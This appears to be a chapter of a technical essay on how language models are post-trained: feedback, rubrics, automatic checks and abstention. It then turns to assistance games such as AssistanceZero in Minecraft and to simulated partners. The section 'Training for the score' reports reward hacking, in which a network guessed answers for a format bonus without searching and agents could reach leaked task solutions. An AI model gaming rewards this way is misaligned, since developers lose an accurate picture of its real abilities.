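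If training uses only the judgment of which reply in a pair is better, each pair provides at most one bit. All 82,000 pairs then provide at most about 10 kilobytes, about as much as a few pages of plain text. This is far too little to specify what people want in every situation, but it can be enough to select among ideas of a good reply that the network has already formed. The result therefore depends heavily on what the network learned in pretraining.

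All these figures come from unusually open projects. Chang and colleagues complain that most accounts of post-training resemble system cards and leave out the details another team would need. Outsiders generally cannot find out how many comparisons crowd workers make for the leading companies, how many reinforcement learning tasks involve a person, or how much weight those companies give human ratings relative to automatic checks. The leading companies can afford more annotation and can learn from their own users' reactions, so more human judgment may go into the best-known models than these figures suggest. The figures do support Shah's expectation that people would be absent from most training, at least for models built like the open ones.

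### Feedback from models and written rules

In 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a method in which developers write a list of principles and a model uses it to criticize, revise and compare replies. Such a list conveys normative information efficiently, because one sentence can influence the scores of millions of replies. But the model still has to interpret that sentence.

Many recipes now use a narrower version, in which each task has its own list of criteria, called a rubric. Chang and colleagues made 13,000 conversations with an average of 2.7 criteria each. A language model played the user and tried to make the assistant fail by changing earlier requirements and adding distractions. One criterion is that the reply avoids dishes with shellfish, because the user mentioned an allergy in her first message. Another model judged the criteria that a program could not check. This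 gives the assistant useful practice in remembering what a user said. But the user and her allergy are invented, and the assistant is rewarded only for considering wishes that a model thought of.

Rubrics can also omit things that matter. If a rubric for a dinner plan leaves out a guest's shellfish allergy, a plan with prawns can get full marks. A cook who knows the guest would avoid prawns without a written rule. In his summary of the interview, Shah noted that demonstrating what you want seems more robust than stating the goal directly.

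For open-ended chat, Ettinger and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model score the quality of each reply from 0 to 1, without task-specific criteria or a reference answer. The scores therefore reflect the model's standard of quality rather than the user's.

Models can write the tasks too. For some of Olmo 3's programming exercises, a model rewrote a problem, produced a solution and generated tests for it. The developers kept the exercise if the solution passed more than 80 percent of the tests, and threw away the tests it failed. This removes many bad tests, but if the solution is based on a slight misreading of the problem, it also removes the tests that could have revealed the mistake. If the tests count as the intent, as Laidlaw and colleagues suggested, then a model has chosen a $\theta$ that no person may ever have wanted.

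### Why automatic checks give no reason to ask

NVIDIA's training collection for its model Nemotron-3-Nano shows what verifiable tasks usually look like. According to *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026), it has 93,244 tasks in seven groups. Six of the groups call for a single reply, so a network that replies with a question gets no second turn to do the task. These six cover science questions, competition mathematics, programming, instruction following and output in a fixed format. In the paper's experiments, a reply earns 1 if an automatic check accepts it and 0 otherwise.

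When the prompt states everything that the check looks for, the network already knows $\theta$. No answer could change what it should do, so the value of information is zero. Asking is then simply a way to fail. Olmo 3's training compares the reward $r_i$ of each attempt with the average for all attempts at the same prompt:

$$A_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

Attempts with a positive $A_i$ become more likely, and those with a negative $A_i$ become less likely. Suppose that out of 16 attempts, 12 are correct, 3 are wrong and 1 asks a question. The average is 0.75, so each correct attempt gets $+0.25$. The question gets $-0.75$, the same as each wrong answer.

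Sometimes the prompt leaves something open. For example, many exercises might require a program that sorts names, without specifying whether capital letters should affect the order. If the hidden tests ignore capitals in 60 percent of these exercises but not in the rest, the network gets an average reward of 0.6 by always ignoring capitals and 0.4 by never ignoring them. It gets no reward for asking, because nobody will reply. So it learns to ignore capitals every time. It has learned something about intent, but only what the people or models who write tests tend to check.

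Now suppose that only 30 percent of the people who use the finished network want it to ignore capitals. If it keeps ignoring them, it satisfies only that 30 percent. Asking a question would let it satisfy everyone, with a penalty $c$ for the user's time and patience, so asking is better whenever $c$ is below 0.7. During training, the same question was worth 0.6 less than guessing. Nothing in the exercise indicates that the situation has changed.

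Developers also tend to remove tasks that would let a network practice noticing missing information. The K2 team dropped questions that were ambiguous and had several correct answers. Chang and colleagues removed instruction-following conversations if a strong model failed all four of its attempts, since these were probably impossible to answer well. They also reduced the number of cases where the network should decline, so that it would not refuse too often. These choices make the reward more reliable, but they also teach the network that a prompt nearly always contains the information needed to respond.

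This argument is limited because reinforcement learning directly changes only behavior that appears in the network's attempts. A network rarely asks questions about a complete mathematics problem, so training on such problems provides few chances to discourage asking. If this training makes the network worse at handling incomplete requests, it must be because a habit of always answering carries over to them.

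### What happens when developers change the mix

There is evidence that the habit carries over. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that standard reinforcement learning made models more likely to answer unanswerable questions with unjustified confidence. The researchers built a set of mathematics problems that had no solution, though this was not obvious. When these problems made up 10 percent of the training data, models learned to recognize when they could not know the answer, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary problems. A share as high as 50 percent could reduce accuracy. So a fairly small share of the training data can change the habit, though declining to answer is different from finding out what the user meant.

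The K2 team used part of its reinforcement learning to train this skill. In one set of prompts, half the questions had answers and the network was supposed to abstain on the other half. On a question with an answer, a correct reply earned 1, a wrong one 0 and abstaining 0.25. On the others, abstaining earned 1 and any answer 0. A network that could not tell the two kinds apart would average 0.625 by always abstaining and at most 0.5 by always answering. If it knew that a question had an answer, it would earn the most on average by giving its best guess whenever it was more than 25 percent sure. The choice of rewards is a normative decision about how bad a wrong answer is, and the same rewards apply to questions about film trivia and medicine.

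After abstention training, the network's score for avoiding false answers on a factual test rose from 15.1 to 20.8, while its accuracy hardly changed. The score reached 34.9 after the team merged this network with others it had trained on different skills, so abstention training does not account for all of the improvement.

Other researchers reward questions themselves. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) describes training on problems with a missing premise. The network gets the highest reward for asking for the premise, less for giving an answer conditional on it, and less again for abstaining. The method penalizes unsupported assumptions. This gives the network a reason to ask even though nobody replies, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the question proves useful. *SpeakRL* (2025) applies verifiable rewards to longer dialogues, and scores both when the network asks and what it asks.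 Developers can also provide someone who can answer, as the K2 team did with a simulated user in some of its tool-use exercises.

Ettinger and colleagues compared how prompts from different sources affect instruction following. They fine-tuned an older model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training, each time adding up to 100,000 examples from one other source. The table gives results on two tests. IFEval contains requests whose requirements a program can check, such as a length limit. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers the fine-tuned model's reply to a reference reply.

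| Added to the reasoning examples | IFEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.7 | 19.0 |
| Chats from WildChat and OpenAssistant | 48.8 | 38.5 |
| Synthetic prompts with precise requirements | 70.4 | 34.2 |
| Safety prompts | 40.9 | 33.0 |
| SYNTHETIC-2, a set of verified reasoning examples | 53.4 | 26.9 |

Requests from real conversations helped most with chat, while synthetic prompts helped most with requirements that a program can check. This fits the idea that a network gets better at whatever its data convey. But the comparison is rough because adding a source also made the training set larger, and because a model rather than a person judged the chats.

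The two kinds of skill can also conflict. During the extra reinforcement learning that turned Olmo 3 into Olmo 3.1, the score on IFBench, a harder test of checkable requirements, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while the AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Training on human preferences can also make a network worse at following instructions. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) applied a reward model based on human preferences only when the network reasoned before answering. Applying it when the network answered directly as well had weakened instruction following so much that the network could not fully recover the gains from earlier training with automatic checks.

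### Training for the score

A network can also earn a reward without doing what the developers intended. When Chang and colleagues trained a network to search the web, they at first gave a small bonus for putting a final answer in the required format. The network learned to collect the bonus by guessing, without using its search tools. The team then removed the bonus and required at least two successful tool calls for any positive reward. A network could still answer from memory and make two pointless searches, so the team checks the network's actions for this.

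The K2 team gave its agents a software access token so that they could download more material from GitHub, the code-sharing site. By mistake, the token also gave them access to the team's private files, which included solutions to the training tasks. An agent that found these solutions could have passed the checks without learning the skill. The team also found that when it trained the network for office work, the score that training optimized rose from 58.9 to 80.2, but about half of this increase came from avoiding penalties for faulty tool calls. Avoiding faulty calls is useful, but the result shows that a rising reward can be a poor measure of how many more tasks a network can complete.

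Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer learning from human feedback, argued in his essay *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) that this kind of problem could become catastrophic. Machine learning makes it easier to reach goals that people can measure, but much of what they care about is hard to measure. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime. Christiano worried that as AI systems grow more capable, their pursuit of measurable goals could shape society's future more than people's intentions do.

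Guessing to earn a format bonus is far from catastrophic, and Chang and colleagues caught it during their ordinary work, but it illustrates Christiano's reasoning. The training process gets information about what the developers want only through the score, so a guess that earns the bonus counts as a success. Developers have to notice for themselves that such a guess isn't what they wanted, and this gets harder as tasks grow longer and fewer people read the results.

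### Does pretraining already supply a good prior?

There is more reason for hope if a network already understands people well when post-training begins. The essay *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* argues this. Earlier work by the same writer showed that behavior alone cannot reveal the goals of someone who may be irrational. A chess player who makes a weak move might want to win and have made a mistake, or might want to lose and have chosen the move on purpose. An observer can decide between these only by making further assumptions about people, which the essay calls normative assumptions.

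Russell had doubted that this matters much in practice. He said it would be ridiculous to think Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. The essay's author agreed about Kasparov, but had sometimes tried to lose at chess against a young daughter and accidentally won. People can tell these situations apart because they understand the context. So the author described a weak move by Kasparov to GPT-3, an early large language model. GPT-3 answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win if he was playing Deep Blue for $700,000, but probably cared more about encouraging his young daughter if he was playing her.

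In an assistance game, this knowledge would supply both the prior over intents and the human model. It would help with Ngo's objection, because developers would not have to specify by hand how people's behavior relates to what they want. It would also explain how a few kilobytes of comparisons can have such a large effect. An assistant would need ten yes-or-no answers to identify which of 1,024 equally likely things a request means, but only two if its background knowledge had already narrowed them to four equally likely meanings.

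The essay raises two reservations. The first is that a language model works with descriptions, so developers would have to make sure that words like "human" and "flourishing" refer to the right things in the world. The second is that people have not settled what these words mean in every future situation, so the system would have to extend them as people would. One reader replied that language is itself a rich model of reality, and did not expect either problem to be a serious obstacle. The author answered that a system pursuing a goal stated in words would be under pressure to shift the words' meaning, since that could make the goal easier to reach.

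Another reader tried the chess prompts on two versions of GPT-3. The version that OpenAI had trained with human feedback gave the same sensible answers. The original gave many different answers that were creative but unhelpful. This was an informal test of old models, but it fits the forum example at the start of this section. Pretraining can teach a network what a thoughtful observer would say about Kasparov without making the network answer that way.

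The prior also depends on which network the developers start from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that values from pretraining persist in reward models built on pretrained networks. One analysis ranked single words by the score a reward model gave them. For a reward model based on Google's Gemma, high-scoring words included "sonder" and "stardust" early in training, and "wonder", "sonder" and "possibility" at the end, more than 8,000 steps later. For a model based on a different network, they included "imagination" and "curiosity" at the start and "love" and "life" at the end. Even harmless-looking preferences like these matter, because developers use reward models to represent what people want.

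Even an excellent prior describes only people in general. An assistant with such a prior can know that most people want names sorted without regard to capitals, or that a father playing chess with his daughter may not mind losing. Better priors make questions less valuable on average, because the assistant has less to find out. They help least when people who make similar requests want different things. In those cases the assistant has to learn from the person it is helping, and training on automatically checked tasks gives it almost no practice at that.

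## Can a neural network be trained by solving an assistance game?

Training a network to play assistance games well would give it practice at learning from the person it helps. Researchers had done this in tiny grid worlds by 2019 and in a Minecraft building game by 2025. In 2026, several teams tried something similar with language models.

### Early helpers in grid worlds

Woodward, Finn and Hausman (2019), in *Training an Interactive Helper*, trained two small networks together on a task set in a row of five cells. Objects of two kinds appeared at the ends of the row. Both networks gained a point when either collected a good object and lost a point when either collected a bad one. Only one network, the "prime", could observe which kind was good. Each move by the prime deducted 0.1 points, so it gained by leaving the collecting to the other network, the helper.

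A prime that trained and played alone averaged 5.99 points out of a possible 10 or so. With a helper, the prime averaged 9.29 points and moved about 4 times per game instead of 29. The prime collected the first object if it was good and stayed still if it was bad. The helper inferred from the prime staying still that the other kind was good.

Woodward, Finn and Hausman, in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), then tested helpers with people. Ten participants collected either lemons or plums on a small grid, and only the participant knew which fruit counted. They averaged 3.8 points alone and 4.2 with a helper. In 12 percent of the games, the helper went after the wrong fruit throughout. In the other games, people and helpers did as well together as two networks that had trained as a pair. One likely reason for these mistakes is that networks that train together develop habits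 that outsiders don't share. In one experiment, both networks in a pair tended to make the same first move, but that move differed from one training run to the next.

### A house that only the human can see

These games had only two possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a far larger game, the Minecraft Building Assistance Game. A human and an assistant move around an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, placing and breaking blocks to build a house. Each location can hold one of ten block types, including air. The intent $\theta$ is the finished house, specified block by block, which only the human can see. The houses come from a collection that people built for an earlier study, and the researchers set some aside for testing.

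Let $d(s, \theta)$ be the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn the current state $s$ into the finished house. The reward for a step that leads to a new state $s'$ is the progress made:

$$R = d(s, \theta) - d(s', \theta)$$

A correct action earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1, whichever player takes it.

Some help requires little knowledge of the goal, such as digging out a foundation the human has already outlined. Adding the final decorations requires much more knowledge. The game has no chat, so the assistant can't ask questions and has to learn from what the human builds and what she breaks of the assistant's work.

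### Why standard training learned to do nothing

Laidlaw and colleagues first fixed a human model based on imitation of real players, which turned the game into an assistance POMDP. They then trained the assistant with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an action more likely when it leads to more reward than expected. The assistant easily learned to build a house it could see, but it built almost nothing when the house was hidden. The simulated human took 200 place and break actions alone and 203 with the assistant, which contributed 0.0 percent of the house.

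Suppose an untrained assistant has a 10 percent chance of placing the right block. Placing a block then changes the reward by $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$ on average, while standing still leaves it unchanged, so the easiest thing to learn early in training is to stop building. To get past this stage, PPO has to learn what the house will look like and how to act on that knowledge at the same time, from a single stream of rewards. These rewards are noisy because even a sensible guess about a block is sometimes wrong, and because they include rewards for the human's actions, which the assistant influences only indirectly.

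The researchers tried several remedies. In the best version, they removed the network's memory of earlier steps, rewarded the assistant only for its own actions and gave it extra training in choosing block types. This assistant contributed 7.2 percent of the house and reduced the human's actions to 191. But rewarding it only for its own actions changes the assistance game itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that such an assistant might gain by preventing the human from building, so that it could place the blocks itself.

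### How AssistanceZero plans

The AssistanceZero algorithm separates predicting the goal from choosing actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess by searching through possible continuations. That search requires knowing the state each move leads to and its reward. In the Minecraft game, the next state depends on the human's action, and the reward depends on a house that the assistant cannot see. AssistanceZero therefore trains a network to predict the human's actions and the reward.

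The network takes in the history of play, $h$, and has four sets of outputs, called heads:

- The policy head gives a probability $\pi^\phi(a_R \mid h)$ for each action the assistant could take.
- The value head estimates the total reward still to come, $\hat V^\phi(h)$.
- The goal head gives its predictions about the finished house, $\hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h)$.
- The human-action head gives a probability $\hat p^\phi(a_H \mid h)$ for each action the human might take next.

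Here $\phi$ stands for the network's weights. There are more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, too many for the goal head to give each one a probability, so it gives a probability for each block type at each location, about 11,000 numbers in all. With this simplification, the head can express that the roof is equally likely to be stone or wood, but not that the roof will match the walls. The network can still change its prediction for the roof once the human places a stone block in a wall.

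To choose an action, the assistant simulates many possible futures, 100 of them at each step during training. Each simulation works like this:

1. Starting from the current history, the search picks the assistant action with the highest value of

$$Q(h, a_R) + c\, \pi^\phi(a_R \mid h)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(h, b)}}{1 + N(h, a_R)}$$

2. It draws a human action from the human-action head and works out the resulting state.
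3. It estimates the reward for the step by averaging over the goal head's predictions.
4. It repeats these steps until it reaches a history that no earlier simulation has visited, where the value head estimates what the rest of the game is worth.
5. It uses the total to update the averages for all the actions along the way.

In the formula, $Q$ is the average result of the simulations that have tried an action, and $N$ counts those simulations. The other part of the formula favors actions that the policy head rates highly but the search has rarely tried, and $c$ sets how strongly it favors them. After the last simulation, the assistant is most likely to take the action that the search tried most often.

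Each simulated human action becomes part of the history, so the goal head's predictions change during the search. If an assistant action would lead the human to reveal what she wants, its estimated value can include the benefit of the better choices that follow. The assistant can therefore choose an action partly for the information it would provide.

### What each part of the loss does

The assistant plays with the simulated human in many copies of the game at once. The researchers then adjust the weights to reduce this loss over the recorded steps, and the cycle repeats:

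$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\Big[\lambda_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_t^{\text{search}} \,\|\, \pi^\phi(\cdot \mid h_t)\big) + \lambda_2 \big(\hat V^\phi(h_t) - G_t\big)^2 - \lambda_3 \log \hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h_t) + \lambda_4 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat p^\phi(\theta \mid h_t) \,\|\, \hat p_t(\theta)\big) - \lambda_5 \log \hat p^\phi(a_{H,t} \mid h_t)\Big]$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $G_t$ is the discounted reward that the pair earned from step $t$ onward. The five terms have these effects:

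- The $\lambda_1$ term moves the policy head toward the choices of the search, so that later searches start from better suggestions.
- The $\lambda_2$ term moves the value head's estimate toward the reward that actually followed.
- The $\lambda_3$ term raises the probability that the goal head gives to the true house.
- The $\lambda_4$ term keeps the goal head's predictions close to those it made when the step was played, $\hat p_t(\theta)$, because the head otherwise fits too closely to the houses it has seen most recently.
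- The $\lambda_5$ term raises the probability that the human-action head gives to what the human did.

The $\lambda_3$ term trains the network directly to predict $\theta$, the simulated human's goal. The assistant never sees $\theta$ while it plays, but the training program has access to it because the researchers chose the goal. With a real person, there would usually be no complete record of what she wanted.

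In a separate comparison, the assistant performed worse when either memory or the $\lambda_4$ term was removed. The full assistant built 25.2 percent of the house. Without the $\lambda_4$ term it built 18.1 percent, and without memory its mistakes slightly outweighed its correct actions.

In the main test, which used houses not seen in training, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27 percent of the house. With its help, the simulated human took 158 actions instead of 200, and the pair completed 79.8 percent of the house, compared with 70.8 percent for the human alone.

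This design answers part of Shah's objection that developers cannot choose which program training finds. Laidlaw and colleagues wrote the planning procedure themselves and trained a network to supply its predictions. During the search, the assistant acts on an explicit belief about the goal, which a researcher can read from the goal head. But the policy head did just as well without search at test time, building 27.3 percent of the house while the human again took 158 actions. In that case, the assistant is an ordinary trained network, and nothing forces its choices to depend on the goal head's predictions. Even with the search, the belief may be wrong when people or houses differ from those in training.

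### Choosing a simulated human

AssistanceZero needs someone to practice with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games in which five people built houses, half of them alone and half with an experienced player helping. They then compared eight human models:

- Two models learned by reinforcement learning to build houses alone, one with PPO and the other with AlphaZero.
- Three models learned to imitate the recorded players, using the games played alone, the games played with a helper, or both.
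- Three models combined each of these imitators with a planner, a method called piKL.

The table compares some of the models with real people. It shows the versions of the imitator and piKL that used all 18 games. Prediction error is the cross-entropy on the actions of people playing alone.

| Human model | Prediction error | House built after 10 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 99% | 100% |
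| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
| Real people | | 80% | 95% |

The researchers set up the PPO model to approximate the usual noisily rational human, and it predicted real players worst. The imitator predicted them best but built too slowly because its small mistakes accumulated. piKL searches for actions that lead to a finished house, but it starts from the imitator's probabilities, so it mostly tries actions that a person might take. When the researchers shifted weight from imitation to reaching the goal, piKL built faster, completing about as much as people did in ten minutes, but predicted their actions less well.

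They also trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested each assistant with all eight. The assistants trained with piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the PPO and AlphaZero models did worst. The PPO and AlphaZero models are unrealistically efficient, so assistants trained with them learn to interpret behavior that people rarely show.

Encouragingly, 18 recorded games and a planner were enough to build the human model here. But people building a known house have a clear goal, and a planner can work out which actions would help them reach it. Writing a planner for someone drafting a difficult letter would be much harder.

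### Comparison with imitation, and a test with people

Laidlaw and colleagues compared this training with the usual route of pretraining and fine-tuning. As a stand-in for pretraining, they had an imitation model play 10,000 games, removed the goal from the records and trained a network to predict the player's actions. Like code autocomplete, this network acted only when it could predict the human's next action with fairly high confidence. For fine-tuning, they trained it further to imitate the experienced player who had helped in the recorded games. They tried 540 combinations of training settings and kept the best.

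The next table gives results with the piKL human model. These results differ from the earlier ones because this simulated human completes more of the house.

| Assistant | Human actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | |
| Pretraining only | 240 | 2.3% |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26.0% |

The difference is large, but the two methods learned from very different data. The fine-tuned network had only nine games of an expert helper to learn from. AssistanceZero practiced for about 8 million steps with a simulated human and was told the true goal afterward. A company with thousands of hours of expert help to imitate might see a smaller gap. The experiment shows how much an assistance game can add when expert examples are scarce and a usable simulated human is available.

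Sixteen people then tried the assistants. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in random order, alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an experienced human player. They did not know which assistant they had. On average, they rated the fine-tuned assistant's helpfulness 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's 3.1 and the human's 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. After a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break others of the same kind.

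So the assistant's skills carried over from simulated humans to real ones, at least for goals of this kind. The participants were assigned a house and could see it as a transparent blueprint, so they did not have to decide what they wanted, and their goal didn't change as they built.

The study did not test reinforcement learning from human feedback, although the paper presents assistance games as an alternative to it. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that raters usually compare single replies, and that it is hard to judge whether an assistant should have stepped left or up. They add that in language models, fine-tuning alone often performs nearly as well as the full procedure. But raters could have compared longer stretches of play. The results show that AssistanceZero beats imitation in this game, but whether it also beats learning from human ratings is untested.

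### A recipe for language models

Laidlaw and colleagues end with a sketch of how to train a chatbot in the same way:

- The actions are messages, and the state is the conversation so far.
- The hidden $\theta$ is a written description of a task, taken from a large collection of things people might want done.
- A language model plays the user. It knows the task and may have had extra training on real chats.
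- At the end, another language model that knows the task judges whether the assistant has completed it.

If $\theta$ is a set of tests, some of them could be hidden even from the simulated user, which would give the assistant a reason to look for bugs the user would never notice. The researchers expect this kind of training to encourage clarifying questions. They also expect it to reduce deception, because an assistant that fooled the simulated user would still get a low score from the judge.

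Three teams have done close versions of this. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained general chat assistants. Dai, He and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP*, trained an assistant to work out which product a shopper wants. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, trained assistants for mathematics, programming and writing.

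| | Suh and colleagues | Dai and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden $\theta$ | A goal summarized from a real chat | One of 15 similar products | Unstated requirements and reference answers |
| Reward | Scores from two judge models that see the goal | Rank given to the right product, minus a cost per turn | Known answers, tests or overlap with a reference text, minus a small cost for the user's effort |
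| Parameters of the trained network | 1.5 and 3 billion | 9 billion | 8 billion |

Of these projects, the one by Suh and colleagues follows the recipe most closely and is the only one that tested its trained assistants with real users. In a study with 283 participants, people preferred an assistant trained with a language model playing the user to the untrained assistant 51 percent of the time, which is no detectable gain. They preferred the trained assistant 58 percent of the time when the simulated user had learned from real users' messages. The recipe can therefore work, but a poor simulated user can cancel its benefit.

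Dai and colleagues reward the assistant for identifying what the shopper wants rather than for buying it. Reinforcement learning raised how often the network ranked the right product first, from 15.2 to 23.6 percent of cases. Random guessing would give about 7 percent. On an easier version with five products to find, the trained network succeeded 27.5 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for human assistants.

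The method of Zeng and colleagues is the closest to AssistanceZero's algorithm. Before showing a draft, the assistant predicts how the user will reply to it, and revises the draft if the predicted reply expresses dissatisfaction. During training, the simulated user also replies to the drafts the assistant discarded, and a term in the loss trains the network to predict all these replies. This term serves the same purpose as AssistanceZero's $\lambda_5$ term.

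The full method scored 79.6 percent in mathematics, compared with 74.1 percent for plain reinforcement learning. In programming it passed 51.1 percent of tests, compared with 48.9 percent, a difference smaller than the margin of error. The researchers also trained versions with the same drafting procedure but without the prediction term. Adding the term improved the score in all six comparisons and reduced the number of replies the simulated user had to give, by 8 percent in programming and 17 percent in writing. This suggests that learning to predict the user helps language models too, although most of the individual improvements are small.

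The assistant asked fewer clarifying questions than expected. After training, questions made up about a third of its actions in writing tasks, 3 percent in programming and none in mathematics. When the researchers pushed it to ask more, its scores fell. The mathematics problems were complete as stated, so there was little to ask. In programming, the assistant could show a draft and let the user correct it. The total penalty for the user's effort was at most 0.01, while the task was worth up to 1, so corrections barely lowered the reward. Real users may mind reading a flawed program more than this small penalty reflects, and an assistant trained with a larger penalty might ask more questions.

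PPO failed in Minecraft, but Suh, Zeng and their colleagues got some improvement from a related algorithm without tree search. The most likely explanation is that pretraining had already taught their networks a great deal about what people ask for and how they reply, while the Minecraft network had to learn this from scratch. Language models may therefore not need every part of AssistanceZero. The main results don't test the prediction about deception. A judge that knows the task can still have biases that an assistant learns to exploit, so Suh and colleagues used different judges for training and evaluation.

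Nguyen-Hien and colleagues avoid training because they consider existing methods for solving assistance games unusable when goals are stated in ordinary language. Their program has a language model propose several possible intents, weighs them by how well they fit the conversation, and simulates the results of asking or acting. On household planning tasks with simulated users, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, compared with 44 percent for a network fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. As in AssistanceZero, people wrote the planning procedure and a network supplies the predictions.

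Another approach avoids estimating $\theta$. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, used only existing text, with no human feedback, to train a coding assistant to increase the user's empowerment, meaning her ability to bring about the changes she wants. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78 percent of the time, and it made 38 percent fewer suggestions. The assistant is designed to leave important decisions to the user, so it doesn't need to know as much about how she would make them.

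### Teaching the assistant in one round

AssistanceZero keeps the human's policy fixed during training, so the simulated human never learns to teach. Woodward's networks learned to teach each other, but partly through habits that a newcomer wouldn't know. Lazarski and Fisac look for signals that a human and a robot could work out separately, starting from what a person would do alone.

In their block task, both shapes need two more blocks, and only the second shape needs one of them on top. Each correct block earns 1 and each incorrect one loses 1. The robot's reasoning has four levels:

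1. A person acts as though alone.
2. A simple robot learns from that person by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and sometimes picks a worse action.
3. A teaching human anticipates how the simple robot will respond.
4. The real robot interprets what it sees as the choice of a teaching human.

Suppose the simple robot gives the first shape a 20 percent chance and chooses its actions with $\beta = 1$. If the human starts with a side block, the robot's belief in the first shape rises to 33 percent, and it adds a top block about 66 percent of the time. If she starts with a top block, the robot becomes certain that she wants the second shape, and it adds the side block about 88 percent of the time. A teaching human who wants the second shape expects a reward of 1.32 from starting at the side and 1.76 from starting on top, so she starts on top. If she wants the first shape, she starts at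 the side, since a top block would be wrong. The real robot can work this out, so when it sees a side block it concludes that she wants the first shape, however unlikely that seemed before.

The signal depends on the simple robot sometimes choosing badly. If it always chose the best action, it would complete the second shape after either start, and the teaching human would have no reason to prefer the top block. With $\beta = 10$ for the simple robot, her advantage from starting on top shrinks from 0.44 to about 0.0025. The real robot would then have to assume that people notice differences this small.

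Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies for the whole game under two conditions. Each goal must have best teaching actions that no other goal shares, and the human must give up nothing by using them. The paperclip example meets neither condition, because the human has only three possible mixes for infinitely many values of $\theta$ and gives up 0.02 when she teaches. For games that meet both, their algorithm finds the strategies in time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. They tested it by calculating the robot's beliefs in the two-shape task for different starting beliefs and levels of human rationality. The test had no human participants, and the method doesn't use a neural network.

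The Minecraft game has about 20,000 possible actions and vastly more goals, so one action cannot identify which house to build. Players have to reveal the goal gradually, and repeated play of the kind Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyze would give them more chances to settle on signals. A written message can distinguish far more goals than placing a block can, but the one-round algorithm would have to consider every message the user might send.

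## What can stand in for people who are absent during training?

A network that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than people can give it. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent on a cooking game for 3 billion steps. They tested it and five others with 73 people, who played roughly 100,000 steps in all. Those people would have had to repeat the study about 30,000 times to supply the training steps. Suh and colleagues point out that simulation also spares people from dealing with half-trained assistants.

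AssistanceZero was trained with a simulated person that combined a planner with a model imitating human players. Other researchers have used copies of the assistant, simple mathematical models of a person, or language models playing users as stand-ins. Some have looked for a training objective that doesn't require a goal. Each approach should be judged by how well the finished assistant works with real people.

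### Partners that learned from copies of themselves

In self-play, an agent practices with copies of itself. This works very well for Go, where an opponent's mistake can only help. But in a cooperative game, a partner's mistake hurts both players, especially if the agent was counting on the right move. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which an agent expects its partner to complete a plan worth 8, but the partner does something else and both get 1.

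The researchers tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a kitchen, where they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it, and both earn 20 points. In each of five kitchens, the researchers recorded 12 to 17 usable games played by pairs of people. They used half of the recordings to train a network to imitate people, then trained an agent to cook with this imitator. Other agents trained only with copies of themselves or with a population of similar agents.

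Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person paired with one kind of agent. The agent that had practiced with the imitator did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In a kitchen with two pots, one self-play agent used only the top pot and waited for the human to deliver a soup from it while the human was filling the other one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents moved as if everyone would walk the same way around, and kept bumping into people until the people gave way.

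The human imitator's advantage was smaller with real people than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around the other agents' habits. The imitator also played poorly in two of the kitchens. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) later compared games by such imitators with the original human games and found that the imitators did not cover the full range of human play. An agent can therefore do well with an imitator and still meet unfamiliar behavior from people.

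*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021) uses a method called Fictitious Co-Play, which needs no human data. It trains an agent with a group of self-play agents and with saved copies of them from earlier in their training. The early copies play badly, so the agent has to cope with partners of different skill. The agent scored significantly higher with people than agents trained by self-play or with a human imitator, and people strongly preferred it. So a varied set of artificial partners can prepare an agent to work with people better than an imitator built from a small amount of human data.

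Most of this research trained and tested agents in the same kitchens. Carroll and colleagues had guessed that self-play might work better if one agent learned many kitchens, since it would need more general habits. According to Zhang and colleagues, Kunal Jha and others found in 2025 that self-play did work better this way. But in a simpler game where two players have to meet at the same spot, a self-play agent trained on many layouts scored about half as much as Zhang and colleagues' method when both the partner and the layout were new.

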